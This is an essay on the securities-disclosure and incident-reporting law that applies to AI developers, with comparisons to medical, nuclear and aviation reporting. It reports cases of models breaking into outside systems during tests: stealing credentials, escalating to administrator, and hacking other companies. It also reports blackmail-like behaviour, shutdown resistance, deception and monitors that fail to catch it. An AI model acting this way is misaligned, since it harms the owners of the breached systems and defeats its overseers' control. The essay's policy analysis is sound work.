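According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also said that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which avoids the problem in the Alphabet and Facebook cases.

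Anthropic had already disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing its test records in response to the Hugging Face breach. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that this disclosure and OpenAI's did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

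Anthropic therefore submitted its confidential draft in June without knowing about an incident that was already months old. If it had sold shares then, it could have honestly described unauthorised access as only a possibility, but it might have been liable anyway. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a materially misleading registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company knew of the problem. They would still have to show that the incident was material.

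This gives a developer a good reason to search its records before it sells shares, which SB 53's reporting deadline does not.

Anthropic phrased some of its warnings as possibilities, which could mislead readers if the problems had already occurred. For example, the company wrote that its ability to measure alignment "may decline". If its researchers had already found that their tests worked less well on newer models, a reader could fairly object that the decline had begun. Similarly, the warning about internal use would be misleading if staff had already caught a model sabotaging safety research, but accurate if they had only worried that one might.

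Anthropic also stated that it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. How much this reassures an investor depends on how thoroughly the company looked. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. For instance, if staff had read only the models' final answers, investors might reasonably expect the company to say so.

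A prospectus does not have to list every incident. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, as ABC News noted in its coverage of the filing. Another Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications on a live government website. Neither event is likely to affect the value of a trillion-dollar company by itself, though both were embarrassing enough to become news. A series of similar events would matter more to investors because it could suggest that the company lacked control of its agents.

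### Whether the prospectus understates the danger

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the company's prospectus for mentioning existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and played down both the danger and its willingness to bear costs for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

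Anthropic's leaders have described the risk more starkly elsewhere, which supports Nolan's argument. He notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. "Concerns have been raised" is a weak description of that belief. In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

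An investor who read only the prospectus would know that some people at Anthropic were worried, but not that the chief executive was one of them or how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Anthropic has a reasonable legal answer. Amodei's estimate was public, so it was already part of the total mix. It is also a personal judgement about AI in general, on which experts disagree widely, and the company would have had trouble defending any single figure. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) notes that the sentence about extinction is conditional. Some people who quote it as an admission leave out the words about safeguards.

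The prospectus also covers many smaller problems that are more likely to affect an investor, such as failed safeguards, misuse, uninsurable accidents, disputes with the government and computing contracts that Anthropic must pay for even if demand falls. For example, the company lost almost three weeks of sales of two models because of the June export controls, although no one was harmed. While the controls were still in force, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected government intervention.

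Anthropic had mixed incentives. Specific warnings help a company defend itself in court, because investors cannot easily claim they were not told about a risk. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, also reports the company's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer could well advise including every risk but describing each one cautiously, and the result would look much like Anthropic's prospectus.

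The length of the risk section creates a separate problem. The Supreme Court worried in 1976 about burying shareholders in trivial information, and this section spreads its most serious warnings among routine ones over 90 pages. Analysts and journalists found the serious warnings within hours, but only because many people were looking.

The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day. This is weak evidence that the prospectus told investors enough about catastrophic risk, because a share price can reflect only what shareholders stand to lose.

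### What shareholders and the public can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. The effect is easiest to see with Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion before it went public (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026).

If one of Anthropic's models had a 0.1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, the public's expected loss would be $5 billion. Shareholders would lose everything if the company had to pay for the harm, but their shares are worth only $965 billion in total, so their expected loss would be at most $965 million. For someone with $10,000 in shares, the expected loss would be at most $10.

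In general, if *p* is the probability of the accident, *H* the harm and *V* the value of the company:

public's expected loss = *p* × *H*

shareholders' expected loss = *p* × the smaller of *H* and *V*

The second formula assumes that the company pays for all the harm it causes until it has nothing left. The public's loss is before any compensation. With a probability of 0.1 percent, the losses are:

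| Harm | Public's expected loss | Shareholders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $965 billion | $0.965 billion | $0.965 billion |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $0.965 billion |
| $50 trillion | $50 billion | $0.965 billion |

Shareholders have as much at stake as the public until the damage from an accident exceeds the value of the company. Any further damage costs them nothing more. In practice, shareholders would often lose less than the formula gives, because victims may be unable to prove that the model caused their losses. They could also lose more from a small accident if it drove customers away.

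If a dispute with a large customer had a 10 percent chance of taking $50 billion off the value of the company, the shareholders' expected loss would be $5 billion, more than five times their expected loss from the catastrophe. A reasonable investor would want to hear about the dispute first, while almost everyone else would care more about the catastrophe.

At November's $1.5 trillion valuation, the shareholders' expected loss from the $5 trillion accident rises to $1.5 billion, so a more valuable company has more reason to worry about large accidents. The public's expected loss is still more than three times as high.

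Catastrophic risk can still be material under *Basic*. Losing the entire company is the largest loss a shareholder can suffer, and even a small chance of it may belong in a prospectus. But investors have no financial reason to ask whether the accident would cost $5 trillion or $50 trillion, while a government deciding how strictly to regulate the company would want to know.

The risk that AI causes human extinction is of little help to a purely financial investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and government bonds, though it might affect many other decisions. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shareholders would be no worse off than the bondholders.

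Investors with broad portfolios are closer to the public's position. If an accident did $5 trillion in damage to the economy, a worker whose pension fund holds shares in hundreds of companies would lose far more than the fund's stake in Anthropic. Direct Message News reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a related concern before the listing, writing to Amodei that someone should examine the risks more closely before ordinary investors' savings depended on them. However, courts usually ask what matters to someone trading the company's own shares, so they give little weight to losses in the rest of the pension fund.

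Chakravorti, a business school dean, makes a broader version of this criticism. He argues that Anthropic described how harms might become costs to the company but did not account for the harm its products could do to everyone else. He says the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions people losing their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

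Anthropic already has a duty that could support such a document. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects, and it must report periodically on how it has served those people. But Delaware requires the company to send this report to its stockholders and does not prescribe any safety tests or incident records. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures under this duty describe effort rather than results.

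### Meta's incident in August 2026

Most companies issue a prospectus only once. After listing, a company files an annual report and three quarterly reports each year, and a Form 8-K when certain important events occur. Meta, listed since 2012, was subject to these requirements when one of its models hacked another company during cybersecurity testing.

Meta disclosed the hack on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks to admit* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular was running the test and that Meta gave its account to the BBC. Meta said a mistake by its evaluation partner had let the model reach the internet (Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). The news came a day after Meta launched Muse Code, which competes with OpenAI's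 and Anthropic's products (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

Meta disclosed the incident through the press. It is unclear whether any of Meta's securities filings mentions the incident, and the company probably did not need to file anything immediately.

US securities law imposes no general duty on listed companies to publish all material news, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil, and an international rule was about to eliminate most of the demand for it. The company did not discuss the rule with investors. When it revealed a fall in its storage business, its shares dropped by about 41 percent.

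The investors argued that an SEC regulation had required Macquarie to discuss the problem. The Court held unanimously that even if it had, investors could not sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud. They could sue over a false statement or a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The SEC can still act against a company that omits something its regulations require.

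For a listed AI developer, the duty to disclose a containment failure therefore depends heavily on what else the company has said or done. The following examples assume that the failure is material to investors:

| Situation | Must the company disclose it? |
|---|---|
| It has said nothing about how it contains its models | Usually not until its next periodic report, if that report calls for it |
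| It tells customers that its test models cannot reach the internet, knowing that one did | Yes, because the statement is false |
| It tells a newspaper about one incident, implying that it was the only one, and knows of three | Yes, because this is a half-truth |
| It is about to sell new shares | Yes, in the documents for the sale |
| Its executives know about the failure and want to sell their own shares | Yes, or they must not trade |

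A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by saying nothing about safety, much as a vague safety framework reduces it under SB 53.

Meta's next regular opportunity to disclose the hack was its quarterly report for July to September, which must include any material changes to the risks in the last annual report. If Meta had already warned that its AI systems could damage other people's property, and told investors in October that nothing had materially changed, it would have taken a risk similar to Alphabet's. Its best defence would be that the hack was too small to matter to investors and that newspapers around the world had already covered it.

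The size argument is strong. Meta is worth more than $1.5 trillion, so a $100 million claim from the hacked company would be less than 0.01 percent of its value. The same claim against a start-up worth $500 million would be 20 percent. The same failure can therefore be material at a small developer but not at a large one, even if the large one has the more dangerous model.

Materiality depends on more than money, as *Alphabet* shows. Meta had just begun selling a coding agent, and businesses might hesitate to let it into their systems after a Meta model had broken into someone else's. If Meta's sales staff reported that large customers were cancelling orders because of the hack, the hack could become material even if nobody claimed damages.

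Stock exchange rules are stricter than Rule 10b-5. Nasdaq, which lists both Meta and Anthropic, requires companies to promptly disclose any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares. But investors generally cannot sue under an exchange's rules, and the exchange has few penalties short of suspending trading or delisting. EU law makes prompt disclosure a legal duty for companies listed in the EU, although this duty also depends on whether the news would significantly affect the share price.

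### The four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents

The closest thing to an incident report in US securities law is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC introduced in 2023. A listed company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident has four business days to publicly describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business.

The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. Suppose a company finds an intruder in its network on Monday 3 August and decides on Friday 14 August that the incident is material. Its Form 8-K is due on Thursday 20 August. If the deadline ran from discovery, the form would be due on Friday 7 August.

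The SEC limits this freedom by requiring companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". For instance, a company may not postpone a committee meeting to gain time. It also may not wait until it knows everything, but it can file an amendment when it learns more. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. SB 53 has no comparable requirement that a developer decide quickly whether an event qualifies.

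Item 1.05 would still not have covered what happened at Meta. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. Meta's model endangered another company's systems. The definition covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so it might include Irregular's test environment, but it would not include the target's systems merely because Meta's model got into them.

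If the target was a listed company, it might have had to file a Form 8-K telling investors about the attack within days of deciding that it was material. The developer whose model carried out the attack had no such duty. The SEC wrote the rule for companies that are victims of hackers and did not consider a company whose own software attacks others.

The rule could still cover some failures inside a developer. If a model stole passwords on Meta's network or deleted its customers' data, Item 1.05 could apply, since its definition of an incident does not require a human attacker. It could also cover the theft of model weights, because weights are information in the company's systems. In both cases the company would have to disclose the incident only if it found it material to investors, and a very large company might decide it was not.

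No item of Form 8-K specifically covers a capability jump or a bad evaluation result. If a listed developer discovered that its unreleased model could attack power grids, it could lawfully keep this from investors for some time, as long as it had not said anything the finding made misleading. It could also disclose the finding voluntarily under Item 8.01, which companies can use for any event they consider important. Anthropic has been subject to these rules since it listed in November, so investors have no guarantee that it will promptly disclose a fifth containment failure, as it did the first four.

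## How medicine, aviation and nuclear power define a reportable near miss

New York dropped its near-miss definition within months of adopting it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked for AI. Medicine, nuclear power and aviation have collected reports of near misses for decades, under very different rules. To decide whether to report a fault, US makers of medical devices must consider what would happen if it recurred. Nuclear operators check events against a list of reportable events. In aviation, reporting is compulsory for a short list of serious events, and a confidential scheme accepts reports of everything else.

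### Medical devices and the recurrence test

A manufacturer that sells a medical device in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat would be "likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury". Under the federal rule (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*), the report is due within 30 calendar days after the company learns of the event.

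If a drug pump stops without sounding its alarm, the manufacturer must report the failure even if a nurse happens to be in the room and replaces the pump before the patient is harmed. The same failure could harm a patient if no one were there to notice it.

Under its *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the FDA presumes that any device malfunction that has happened once will recur. The manufacturer therefore has to judge only the potential harm, and it must report the malfunction if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". This applies even to faults that technicians can correct during routine service. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again. This presumption lasts until two years pass without another such case, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the risk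 is remote.

The company applies the test first. It can decide not to report if it has information from which a qualified person, such as a physician, nurse or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause serious harm. It must keep that information on file. The FDA generally treats a company as aware of an event as soon as any employee is, a point that California's AI law leaves open.

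FDA's *MDR Data Files* puts the number of device reports at more than two million a year. Officials would have to read about 8,000 every working day to keep up. The public database holds 53,114 device records for 2000 and almost 2.9 million for 2025. Before publication, the FDA removes the identities of the person who reported and the hospital but leaves in the manufacturer's name.

Many device adverse event reports are of little use as a warning. Nearly 30 percent of those from September 2019 to December 2022 were late or had missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Until 2019, the FDA also let some manufacturers file summary reports that did not appear in the main public database.

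Patients can keep getting hurt even after a manufacturer receives reports of harm. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry* describes Philips Respironics breathing machines whose internal parts broke down and released toxic material into users' lungs. The company received thousands of reports of harm between 2010 and 2021. CEPR, a think tank critical of the FDA, blames a system in which manufacturers control the reporting. A lower reporting threshold would not have helped much, because the company already had the information.

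The database also can't show how risky a device is. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, warns that events are substantially under-reported and that the database does not record how many procedures doctors performed. Fifty reports about a device would be alarming if doctors had used it 500 times, but might not be if they had used it a million times.

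Wei and Heim cite more encouraging research, which found that products become safer when users and other members of the public can report problems to a regulator. They think this works best if the regulator can act on the reports.

### Nuclear plants and the list of conditions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the conditions that nuclear operators must report, so operators do not have to predict injuries. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* covers the conditions they must report by telephone, and eCFR's *Licensee event report system* covers those that need a written report.

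| Deadline | Examples of what the operator must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | An emergency at the plant; an authorised departure from its technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned activation of the system that shuts down a running reactor |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to a main safety barrier; a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
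| 60 days | A written account of most such events, with causes and corrective actions |

The near-miss clause covers safety systems that could have failed. An operator need not report one broken backup pump if a second is ready to run, but must report a faulty part that would have stopped both pumps from working, even if nobody needed them that day. The clause also covers mistakes that engineers discover in a design, an analysis or a procedure. An operator may therefore have to file a report when nothing has happened, which AI law rarely requires.

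The nuclear rules are also more precise about tests than California's AI law is. If a safety system activates during a test, the operator need not report it if the activation was "part of a pre-planned sequence", but must report it if the testers did not expect it. A similar rule for AI would exempt the hacking that OpenAI's staff had asked for in July, but not the attack on Hugging Face.

After the first call, the operator must keep the NRC informed throughout the event, including about any "plant behavior that is not understood". California lets an AI developer amend its report but does not require it to. The nuclear operator's later written report must give the cause of each failure, if known, and mention similar events at the same plant. For one category of event, NRC staff estimate that an operator spends four hours on a telephone notice and 80 hours on a written report.

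The operator decides whether an event is on the list, but it has less discretion than a device maker because many of the conditions refer to limits in its licence and NRC inspectors work on site. It reports under its own name.

The NRC expects few enough notices and reports that a handful of officials could read them all. In *Information Collection* (2026), it estimates 563 telephone notices a year from reactors and other licensed sites, such as fuel plants. In 2020, it expected 350 written reports a year from 98 reactors.

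Even so, the nuclear industry's trade association asked the NRC in 2018 to abolish immediate notices for every event short of an emergency, according to NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). The industry said it learns mainly from the written reports and its own database. In June 2024, NRC staff proposed a narrower cut. Each reactor sends about 3.6 of these notices a year, and the proposal would end 2.6 of them, according to figures in NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. The eight-hour notice for safety systems that could have failed is among those that would end, although written reports would still be required. All of the immediate notices were still compulsory in July 2026.

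The analysis concludes that the cut would not weaken the NRC's ability to protect the public. If that is right, most of the telephone notices add little to safety. But NRC staff have warned that dropping some of them could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events. Neither document measures how many accidents the reports have prevented.

The NRC's first list, from 1980, gave operators one hour to report any of 12 types of event, and the agency has amended it three times since, based on experience. Operators can retract a notice that turns out to be wrong, so they risk little by reporting early.

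### Aviation's confidential reports

US rules require aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain listed incidents. The list includes an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls and a crew member becoming too ill to do their job. As with nuclear power, the operator checks the event against the list and does not have to predict what might have followed.

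A pilot might misread an instruction, start to cross a runway and stop when another aircraft appears. The pilot can report this to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has no reporting threshold, so the pilot decides whether the event is worth reporting.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because the agency does not regulate airlines and cannot punish anyone. It removes identifying details from each report, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use the report in an enforcement case. Accidents and crimes are exceptions. These protections give pilots a reason to report their own mistakes, which they might otherwise keep quiet about.

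ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting and cite studies finding that it regularly identifies hazards and produces information unavailable elsewhere. This is good evidence that people learn from the reports, but it does not establish how many crashes they prevented.

US railways copied ASRS with much less success. Their scheme had the same confidentiality and the same operator, NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Legal protection evidently isn't enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. The FAA had involved the aviation industry in designing ASRS from early on.

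### What nine industries suggest for AI

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions and discuss which choices might suit general-purpose AI.

| Dimension | Options | What they suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Consider separate systems, because the two goals often call for opposite designs |
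| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders; regulators or other bodies | Open several channels, because many different people may see part of an incident |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Keep the types distinct, because details of a security flaw can help attackers |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Accept near misses, and do not punish people who report their own |
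| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Use mandates for severe harm and voluntary channels to fill the gaps |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Decide according to who is reporting and whether they fear retaliation |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Investigate incidents and share the lessons in a standard format |

They do not recommend one design, and they say it is unclear whether AI needs a list of reportable events, a threshold based on outcomes or an invitation to report anything worrying. They are more certain that the definition of a reportable incident must be clear. When US car makers faced vague rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over, they denied that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One car maker later recalled cars for the same problems that the regulator had identified.

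They also warn against letting every agency write its own rule. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, which makes the data hard to combine.

The best evidence Wei and Heim cite for compulsory reporting concerns data breaches. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty discouraged careless practices. This suggests that requiring reports can improve safety even before anyone reads them. But Wei and Heim did not compare the costs and benefits of reporting, and they largely set aside attacks on AI systems by outsiders, so their advice applies less directly to stolen model weights. Their seven dimensions also leave out deadlines.

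### The recurrence test applied to AI

To use the medical test on an AI model, a developer would ask whether the model had failed to perform as intended, assume it would fail the same way again, and estimate the harm. An AI version of the test would have to cover every model a developer runs. The FDA's rule covers only devices that a company markets, so a literal copy would exclude the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

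The breach is a malfunction, since nobody wanted the models to attack another company. Because recurrence is presumed, OpenAI can't rely on what might be its best defence, that it has repaired the test environment. The harm is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as "the same failure". A recurrence would probably injure no one if the failure is defined as agents stealing test answers from an AI platform, but it could if the definition covers agents breaking into any organisation that has something useful to them, which could include a hospital.

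A device maker rarely has to guess who a recurring malfunction would affect, because a drug pump always fails next to a patient. For AI agents, someone would have to guess the target. Suppose that for one in 200 of the organisations agents might attack, a break-in would seriously injure somebody. This figure is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one. A single recurrence would then have a 0.5 percent chance of causing such an injury, while 100 recurrences would have a 39 percent chance of causing at least one. The FDA's test concerns a single recurrence, and the agency doesn't specify how small a chance counts as "remote".

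The breach probably should count, because "not remote" is a low threshold, but experts could reasonably disagree. Adding "unauthorised access to another organisation's systems" to the list of harms would avoid that disagreement, since that harm had already occurred.

Deception in a test built to provoke it is harder to classify. If staff tell a model to hide its abilities and it does so, as Astra did, it has performed as intended, so there is no malfunction to report under the medical reporting test. If staff only give the model a reason to lie, and it lies without being told to, that looks like a malfunction. But presuming that it will recur makes less sense than it does for a pump, because the testers may have created a situation that no real user will. To estimate the harm, the developer would have to know how often that situation arises in ordinary use and what the model would be doing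 at the time.

The nuclear rule works better for this case. A lie that the test was designed to produce would be exempt as part of the planned sequence. If the model also copied itself to an outside server, the developer would have to report that. If the test showed that the developer's monitor could not catch the lies, the developer would have to report that a safety system could have failed, unless another safeguard was ready to do the same job. The developer would not need to predict whether the model will ever lie to a customer.

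The test clearly does not require reporting the theft of model weights, which is a bad result. A model still works as intended after a thief copies it, just as a pump does after someone steals it from a warehouse, so there is no malfunction to report.

When model weights are stolen, the main danger comes from the copy the thief already has. The developer cannot recall that copy and usually won't know who has it. Even if the test treated the developer's security as part of the product and the break-in as the failure, the developer would assess only the harm a second break-in might do. Gomez and colleagues propose making every theft of weights reportable, so the developer would not have to forecast harm.

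### Why the comparison only goes so far

The older industries use standard terms to classify failures. The FDA's file of device problem codes has 885 entries, and nuclear operators identify failed components by an industry standard from 1983. These terms let officials notice when the same type of valve has failed at three plants. Wei and Heim find no such consensus on how to classify AI incidents. If agents at two developers each used a stolen password, one developer might report a security failure and the other misalignment, and an agency could miss that the incidents were similar.

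Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI. Thousands of people could have reported that a pilot misheard an instruction at a busy airport, but a report that an unreleased model attacked an AI platform during a hacking test would have pointed to OpenAI even if it didn't name the company, and perhaps to the handful of staff who ran the test. Some of aviation's other voluntary schemes rely on labour unions to help run them, and AI companies have almost no unions. Developers also compete on the technical details that a useful report might contain.

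Models change much faster than reactors or pumps. If the nuclear deadline for written reports had run from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its agents, a full account would have been due on 18 September, 15 days after OpenAI released the more capable Astra. Under the FDA's guidance, two devices generally count as similar only if they share the same basic design, safety-related performance and intended use. A developer could argue that a new model fails this test, so a fault in the old one reveals little about it. A developer could also misuse the two-year presumption by citing two years without an injury as evidence that a fault is harmless, even though it spent most of that time running models it has since retired.

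Shorter deadlines would help with part of this. Under an eight-hour deadline, officials would have received notice about GPT-5.6 Sol more than six weeks before Astra's release. They could have asked OpenAI to show that the new model would not do the same thing, which is more useful than asking whether the old one would do it again.

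## Who should decide what is reported

The developer is almost always the first to decide whether an event is reportable, because nobody else knows about it yet. Suppose an engineer notices that a model under test has contacted an outside server. The engineer's managers look at the logs, decide that the contact was harmless and close the case. No authority can overrule them, because none knows about the contact. Even a victim may know too little to help. Hugging Face saw the attack on its systems in July but could not tell whose models were responsible.

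Most proposals from 2026 therefore let the developer make the first decision about whether to report. They differ on who should write the test the developer applies, and on who could find out that the developer had wrongly failed to report.

### What OpenAI asked for

A company's staff know what a model was supposed to do, so they can recognise unusual behaviour faster than an official could. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as built on this advantage in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Under the law, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies do the checking.

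On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

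In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), described a duty to notify victims. A developer would have to give them prompt written notice if its model got past their security controls without permission and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which incidents that should cover.

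This wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach but covers little else. It would not cover the messages OpenAI noticed in May if the agents had got past only OpenAI's own controls. It probably would not cover the posts on the German wiki either, since anyone could edit the site. Nor would it cover a finding like Astra's hacking ability, which involves no incident. The notice would go to the victim, so the state and the public might still not be told.

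Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier, when it argued for fewer state rules and warned that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

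Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. SB 53 already leaves out most start-ups because they do not train models large enough to count. A small company training its first frontier model has more reason to worry, because the law's duty to report incidents has no minimum revenue. Legislators could limit the new monitoring duty to large developers, which would meet most of Kimura's objection. Kimura also accepted that the rules might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI did, so the idea did not begin as a way to slow competitors.

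Voluntary disclosure can put candid companies at a disadvantage, whatever anyone's motives. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A company that discloses five escapes can look more dangerous than a rival that had 20 and disclosed none. Requiring every company to disclose would reduce this disadvantage, provided that someone could catch companies that hid incidents.

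### A state agency that can revise the list

Arnold and Llerena propose reporting what would most change outsiders' view of the risks. An engineer in the middle of an incident can hardly work that out, so an agency would have to turn the test into specific rules and update them.

For example, an agency could have responded to the Hugging Face breach by requiring a report whenever a model reached the internet from a closed test. If the first 40 reports all described the same two faults, the agency could replace the reports with a quarterly count and ask about something less familiar, such as models that fake their logs. A legislature could make the same changes, but probably more slowly.

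Arnold and Llerena would also give the agency power to investigate, because officials often cannot tell which details they need until after a serious event. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but incidents involving neither could also require one.

California's emergency office, Cal OES, has much weaker powers. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, SB 53 lets it adopt regulations recognising federal incident reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as the state's. This could spare companies from reporting twice, but it does not let the office add events to California's list. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the office lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

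State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. One possible amendment would widen the definition of reportable incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones at large developers. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the advisers include Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

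The order cannot change the definition, because only new legislation can amend SB 53. The order's wording also starts from the incidents of the previous few months, as OpenAI's did, although "a range" leaves room for others. The drafters would still have to define loss of control, which SB 53 leaves undefined.

A more practical objection is that a state agency may not be able to do the job. Arnold and Llerena accept that states will often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security risks. Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years.

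A small office could handle many more reports than it could fully investigate if it sorted them first. As an invented example, suppose a broader law produced 600 reports a year and a full inquiry took 80 hours. Investigating every report would take 48,000 hours, or nearly 27 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. If officials instead spent half an hour reading each report and fully investigated 30, they would need 2,700 hours, or one and a half staff.

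Sorting does give officials much of the discretion the company had before, and they may choose the wrong 30. But they can compare reports from several developers and return to an overlooked report when a second company describes the same fault, neither of which is possible if the first company never reports.

The state would have to compete for people who can do this work. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Cal OES, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

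### Auditors and whom they may tell

Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The announcement does not specify what the auditors may inspect or whether they may report to the state over a company's objection. Those terms largely determine whether an auditor can correct a company's decision not to disclose.

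The first term concerns access. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity after the Hugging Face breach, so they could not establish when OpenAI first knew of the problem. An auditor who saw only finished reports would know even less, because those reports would omit any event the company decided not to report. A useful audit right would include access to the company's internal record of doubtful cases and its reasons for closing them. The auditor could then check a sample against the raw logs.

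The second term concerns the auditor's freedom to speak, for which Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act is a model. If an auditor of a listed company finds a material illegal act that managers have failed to remedy, it may have to report this to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns.

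Under a similar AI rule, an auditor might tell a developer's board on Monday that the company had wrongly classified an incident as harmless. The board would have to tell the state by Tuesday. If it did not, the auditor would have to do so by Wednesday. The company could still argue that the auditor was wrong, but it could not keep the disagreement from the state.

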